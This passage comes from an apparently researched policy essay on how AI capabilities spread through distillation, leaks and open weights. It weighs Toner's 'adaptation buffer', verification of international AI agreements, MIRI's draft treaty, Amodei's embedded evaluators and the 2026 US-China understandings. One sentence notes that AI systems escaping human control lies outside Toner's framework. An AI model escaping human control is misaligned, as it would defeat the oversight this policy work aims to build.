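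Keeping a training method secret can delay replication, but it is hard to say by how much. DeepSeek matched o1 within four months without a published account of how o1 was trained. A state could forbid its researchers to publish, but others may find the same method independently, and employees take what they know to their next job.

Some proposals call for the reverse, publishing new methods. backslashN describes Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make improvements in training public, on the assumption that monitors could watch every group of chips large enough to exploit them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this assumption, because an unmonitored group of chips may already be large enough to be dangerous. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than was assumed in Plan A, so a pause in development could not last as long.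 Nesov replies that this depends on how many operations the dangerous skills require, which nobody outside the companies knows.

### Holding capabilities back or preparing for them

These limits all delay the spread of capabilities, and people disagree about how long the delay should be and how to use it. Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning whichever models are best at the moment, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so only a few developers can reach it, and governments can watch them. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and Toner writes that one which first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

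Toner criticizes a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for keeping dangerous models from terrorists and other malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Nuclear policy is the usual precedent for such limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes the burdens of that policy, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but acknowledges that it was partly enforceable because every bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material that is scarce and hard to make.

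Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had fallen every year. Inspectors would have begun with enrichment plants and ended up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. By the same reasoning, trying to contain a fixed AI capability forever would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

Like AISI, Toner therefore treats the lag between the leading models and widely available ones as time to prepare, and calls it an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when researchers can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when anyone can obtain it. During that time, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, have leading models search for flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations.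 *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also calls for more work on adaptation, to complement measures that change what AI systems can do or who can use them.

A buffer grows if evaluators foresee a skill earlier or if open models gain it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators foresee a skill six months before the first model has it, and that an open model follows six months after that. Defenders then have a year to prepare. If the defence takes 18 months to build, attackers can use the skill for six months before it is ready. Developers could close that gap by delaying the open model by six months, or evaluators could close it by foreseeing the skill six months sooner. Toner supports both approaches, and calls it valuable that the best models now stay private for months before open ones match them.

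The argument for holding capabilities back is stronger when the threat is a rival state. Anthropic argues in its essay that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic would also profit from weaker competitors. Still, Toner's argument against indefinite containment does not apply to Anthropic's proposal, because its goal is a lead at the frontier. Toner considers export controls a realistic way to reduce the number of developers who can build the largest clusters.

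The two approaches can also support each other. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, so a longer American lead would probably extend the buffer beyond its present few months, as long as American companies did not release equally capable weights.

Software offers some evidence that defenders can use the time. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Fable 5 launched in June. This is reassuring but covers only a few months, when attackers did not yet have an open model as capable as Fable 5. Fixing Firefox is also easier than replacing old control systems in a power station, where there may be nobody to write the patch.

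Biology is the hardest case for Toner's approach. Amodei expects a vaccine to take years, so a buffer of six months, or even two years, could end long before one was ready. Some preparations, such as DNA screening and stocks of masks, work against many viruses, and governments can start them before any model poses the threat. Where the defence would still arrive too late, the case for keeping weights private and restricting access to a model's answers is much stronger, even if those limits eventually fail. Pilz and colleagues similarly urge governments to prepare early to restrict capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

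Toner acknowledges that adaptation may also fail. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. Toner also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control, because societies have long experience adapting to new weapons but none dealing with machines more capable than people.

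Some of the dispute may be about terminology. When Toner questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. That is close to Toner's own proposal and far less demanding than trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading.

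## What spreading capabilities mean for declarations and inspections

A government can make its own developers report what they train, but it can't make a rival state do the same. Two states that want to limit each other's AI have to agree on terms, and each needs assurance that the other is keeping them. Arms control treaties often begin with declarations, in which each party states what it possesses or is doing, and add inspections to check them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their largest warships and the tonnage of each.

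A country can declare its battleships and let foreign officers count them without weakening the ships or handing any over. But an exploit may stop working once its owner declares it, and someone who inspects an AI model may leave with the means to copy it.

### Declaring an exploit

If a state declares that it holds 69 exploits, the other side cannot check the number without learning which program each exploit attacks and seeing either its code or a demonstration. Inspectors could then report each flaw to the program's maker, who would patch it. Checking the declaration could therefore make the exploits useless, except against software that nobody maintains.

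Partial disclosure doesn't help much. The owner could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the exploit's file. If the owner reveals the file years later, anyone can recompute the number and confirm that the file existed on the day of the declaration. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the file contains a working exploit. A demonstration on the inspectors' own computer would show that the exploit works, but the inspectors could record everything that reached the machine. Even naming the vulnerable program would help a rival that can use a capable model to search it for flaws.

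A state can safely declare an exploit after the flaw has been patched, because the declaration reveals only what the state used to have. It can also give up a working exploit in a way that anyone can check, by reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Once users install the patch, every copy of the exploit fails on their machines, including any the state kept. The owner of an AI model can prove that it has the model by demonstrating it, as often as it likes, but can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

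### What an inspector could take away

The risk in declaring a model lies in how much the other side learns while checking the declaration.

| What the other side receives | What it can check | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and purpose | Very little | Knowledge that the goal is reachable |
| Chips and operations used in training | Whether the run exceeded a limit | A rough idea of the cost |
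| Test scores | Whether the model has a dangerous skill, if the tester is honest | A target to aim for |
| The full answers behind the scores | Whether the scores are genuine | Training data for a student model |
| Training code and data | Whether the run matches its description | Much of what it needs to replicate the model |
| The weights | Anything the model can do | An exact copy |

Disclosing a model's existence, computing power and scores is fairly safe but carries some risk. DeepSeek matched o1 with little more information than this, though a rival that started further behind would gain less from it.

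Full answers are much more sensitive, and harder to guard than weights because they take up so little space. Suppose a data centre lets only one megabyte per second leave the building. Kimi K3's weights, at 2,800 gigabytes, would take 32 days to get out. A thousand reasoning traces, as many as s1 used, come to about 40 megabytes if each has 10,000 tokens of roughly four bytes, and would take 40 seconds. Inspectors would also tend to ask about the most dangerous skills, so an owner should guard the answers to their tests most carefully.

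### Checking without copying

Inspectors can check some claims without taking anything away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, divides the task in two. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that each model came from the training its owner described and passes the tests the agreement requires. They also have to rule out undeclared computing, whether at hidden data centres or during spare time at known ones.

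One way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random to rerun on a small cluster of chips that both sides have physically secured. The inspectors need to learn only whether the resulting weights match the saved ones.

If the developer faked 5 percent of the intervals, a check of 50 would have a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. If it faked only 1 percent, the chance falls to 39 percent. Even honest results won't match exactly, because chips differ slightly in how they do arithmetic. The inspectors therefore have to allow a margin of error, and a dishonest developer can hide false results within it.

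Inspectors also have to check that the declared runs account for all the computing at a site. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed can perform 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If its owner declares runs totalling 0.9 × 10²⁵, the missing operations would be enough to pretrain a model with 32 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. But if the chips actually ran at 35 percent of their peak speed, the declared runs would account for everything. Power meters help to tell these cases apart, but Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best possible efficiency and the power it should draw among the unsolved problems.

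They describe six layers of checking that could back one another up:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure properties such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the parties' own intelligence services

Baker and colleagues argue that any one of the six layers could verify compliance if states built it fully. The last three need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff. The first three could be more precise, but states could probably get around them until much more research is done. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight student from the earlier example would take about 0.02 percent of that data centre's monthly capacity, far too little to show up in any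 such accounting.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. That is plausible for counting chips, but when inspectors check what the chips are doing, more access also gives them more chances to see code, data and answers. The missing technology therefore matters most where a model's owner has the most to lose from that exposure.

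### How an old list goes wrong

Even a complete and honest declaration becomes out of date, and it does so differently for exploits and for AI capabilities. Suppose a state gains 10 exploits a year and each lasts 6.9 years on average, as in the RAND data. With N exploits in stock, it loses N / 6.9 a year. The stock stops growing when gains equal losses:

10 = N / 6.9, so N = 69

A state that starts with no exploits would have 36 after five years, 53 after ten and 65 after twenty. Their average lifetime matters as much as the rate of discovery. If models that find flaws cut that lifetime to one year, the same effort would support a stock of only 10.

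Suppose the state declares its 69 exploits, the declaration somehow doesn't lead to patches, and nobody updates the list. Suppose also that a separate list names five holders of an AI capability, and that two more acquire it every year.

| Years since the lists | Listed exploits that still work | Exploits missing from the list | Listed AI holders that still hold it | AI holders missing from the list |
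|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 33 | 36 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 16 | 53 | 5 | 20 |

After five years, the exploit list still has the right total, but more than half of its entries no longer work, and an equal number of new exploits are missing from it. Everyone on the AI list still has the capability, but the true number of holders has tripled. Old exploit lists therefore include expired exploits as well as omitting new ones, while the usual problem with an old list of AI holders is that it is too short.

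A company can stop holding a model by going bankrupt or deleting its files, but this is rare compared with new holders acquiring one. Given how LLaMA's weights spread, assuming a steady two new holders a year understates how quickly a list becomes outdated. A list can also be incomplete when it is written, as it would have been while DeepMind was keeping Gopher secret.

Declarations should therefore record events, such as "We trained this model in March and published its weights in June." That statement stays true, and everyone should assume that any group with enough chips can run the model after June. The other side would learn little about who else has the model from a declaration like "We hold this model."

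### What to declare

Five kinds of declaration would cover most of the ways in which capabilities arise and spread:

| What a party declares | How others could check it | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Repeat random parts, and compare the total with the site's capacity | Small runs, including most distillation |
| Computing sites | Chip sales records, satellite images, power use and visits | Small clusters |
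| Releases of weights | Download and test them | Theft, leaks and private transfers |
| Teacher models | Read the training data on site | Copied text that had already spread across the web |
| Large sales of a model's outputs | Compare the seller's records with the buyer's declaration | Buyers behind proxy accounts |

Releases are the easiest to check, because anyone can download the model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Teacher models are much harder to identify, and a declaration would have to define what counts as one. In a commentary on distillation policy, LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that "distillation" now covers using a model as a judge in reinforcement learning as well as training on its output. A declaration that listed only the models whose answers were in the training data would omit a teacher that had only graded the student's attempts.

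If inspectors can read the training data, they may find text generated by a teacher model, which is better evidence of distillation than any test of the finished model. But the data also shows how the developer trained its model, so an inspection could reveal the developer's methods.

Declaring sales would fill a gap left by inspecting the buyer. CNAS notes that distillation produces training data on American companies' computers, which saves Chinese developers from using their own. A count of operations at a buyer's data centre would therefore leave out the computing used to produce that data. Only the seller has a record of it, as ordinary customer traffic.

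But a seller can declare only what it knows, and Anthropic had to work out for itself that the accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign belonged together. A minimum size is also hard to set. One million exchanges per customer would include that campaign but not the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, while a much lower minimum would cover many academics. In written testimony for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that people largely accept distillation of commercial models for research, as long as the researchers aren't building a competing product. An agreement would need to exempt this research, and a company could try to use the exemption to hide a purchase.

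### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed text for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. This makes it much stricter than an agreement under which states only had to declare what they were doing, but a milder agreement could use the same declarations.

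Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Before any run above 10²², a party would have to report the code, the data and the expected number of operations, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run at the training site. Within 120 days, each party would also submit a register of its chip clusters, listing their locations, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would cover clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

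Several provisions limit what inspectors can take away. Staff of a new coalition body could examine training data only under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and inspectors couldn't remove storage devices. The coalition would test models at its own sites or monitored ones and share summaries of the results. No party would get access to another party's model without the owner's permission.

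Other provisions conflict with these. If asked, a developer would have to give the coalition body copies of the model made during training, including the finished one. That body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese verification teams. Read literally, that rule could give one country's weights or training methods to the other. The harm would be limited because the models would have been trained with fewer operations than DeepSeek-V3. Still, any real agreement would have to remove the contradiction.

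A state that suspected cheating could request a short-notice inspection, and the other side would have 24 hours to open the site. But a council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

The draft doesn't mention distillation by name, but it counts fine-tuning as training, so the same limits apply to distilling a model. Distillation takes so few operations that these limits hardly affect it. Training the 32-billion-weight student takes 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of the level at which reporting begins. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, could do this in less than five days. Pretraining the student's base model would break the limit, but people can start from base models already on the internet. Scher and colleagues accept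 that nobody can stop the use of weights released before an agreement, and try only to prevent large modifications by banning further training that uses more than 10²³ operations.

The draft would control larger runs better, because training above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list. The draft's definition of a method includes how developers generate data, so the coalition could refuse to approve training on another model's answers. Scher and colleagues also mention that parties could bar non-members from using their AI models over the internet. That would close accounts in the non-member's own name, but the distillers accused in 2026 allegedly used proxies to hide their identity.

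The draft is stricter about published methods than about model outputs. It would restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or sharply reduces the computing it needs, and forbid parties to fund, teach or publish the prohibited part. *Article VIII*, from a separate, earlier treaty text for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It restricts any new method that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. That wording would clearly cover improvements to the original form of distillation, which reduced the computing needed to run models, but the later draft might not.

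To enforce the research limits, inspectors would interview scientists and track where they work. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, which is few enough to watch. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, and their highest estimate of the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI is tens of millions.

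If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow cyber operations to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and it cites Stuxnet as a precedent. A state that expected to enforce the agreement this way would need exploits the target hadn't patched. It could declare its data centres, but it would have a strong reason to keep its exploits secret.

### Who stays outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want almost every country to join an agreement. Members could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be forbidden. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and let the others remove or disable its large clusters,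 but it would keep what it had learned from other members' models.

In practice, people who already have open weights are outside any agreement, even if they live in a member state. The draft's memory limit would apply to some of them. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, so anyone who kept all of Kimi K3 in chip memory at 8 bits per weight would have to register the cluster. A model with 750 billion weights, such as the one behind GLM-5.4, would fit on ten H100s and need no registration. The draft would also let registered sites keep running existing models, so registration wouldn't remove a capability from its holders.

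### The argument from counting chips

Many people who work on verification think that AI is easier to verify than cyber weapons, because developing AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft concedes that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and proposes controlling hardware for that reason. Writing an exploit requires no comparable hardware, since a few skilled people can do it on ordinary computers in an office that would look normal in satellite images.

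The chip supply is also unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might even visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

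This argument is convincing for very large training runs but gets weaker as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The draft gives parties 120 days to register everything, but its timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a tenfold range that shows how poorly anyone has counted chips so far.

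The number of chips that matters is also shrinking. By one estimate, the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. To keep restricting the same capability, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this decline, so counting chips works in the long run only if the parties can also verify limits on research, which is much harder.

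A chip count measures what someone could train or run, not which models they have. The same 20 chips could hold an approved medical model or stolen weights. Chip counts can support a limit on the next generation of large models, and no similar measure could support one on exploits. But governments can't learn from chip counts how many others already have the current generation of models.

### Evaluators inside companies

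In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a plan for slowing the rate at which models improve without halting training. Each leading company would first let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as verification allowed.

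Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. It also proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier.

An embedded evaluator can see almost everything a declaration might leave out, including small distillation runs. The arrangement works because the evaluator keeps the company's secrets, but others may learn little from the inspection, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. This is a serious problem between rival states, since China has little reason to rely on an American evaluator's summary, and an American company could reasonably refuse to give a Chinese evaluator the same access as an employee. The draft agreement at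 least puts inspectors from both countries at the same site.

Amodei also differs from MIRI on the goal. The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its lead in computing power. The Toda Peace Institute objects that risks as large as those Amodei describes extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It wants a United Nations process on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks helping to set standards for testing and reporting. Wider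 membership would help with releases and chip sales, which can happen anywhere. It would also bring more inspectors near sensitive code, so a global body would need stricter limits on access than two governments might accept from each other.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei welcomed the channel.

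Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

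As reported, neither understanding requires a country to declare its models, chips or training runs, or allows the other country to inspect them. The incident channel comes closest to a declaration, but a government would use it to tell the other about a model only after something had gone wrong. The promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer can't see whether a person or a program approved an attack.

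Both steps resemble the first of six stages that Scher and colleagues suggest on the way to a full agreement. That stage includes promises not to use AI for certain purposes and early efforts to track chips. In the second stage, the United States and China would give each other confidential yearly disclosures about their most important AI systems. These would state each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but leave out weights and algorithms. Each country would also tell the other before starting a major training run. A state could share almost all of this without giving its rival much help in copying a model. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
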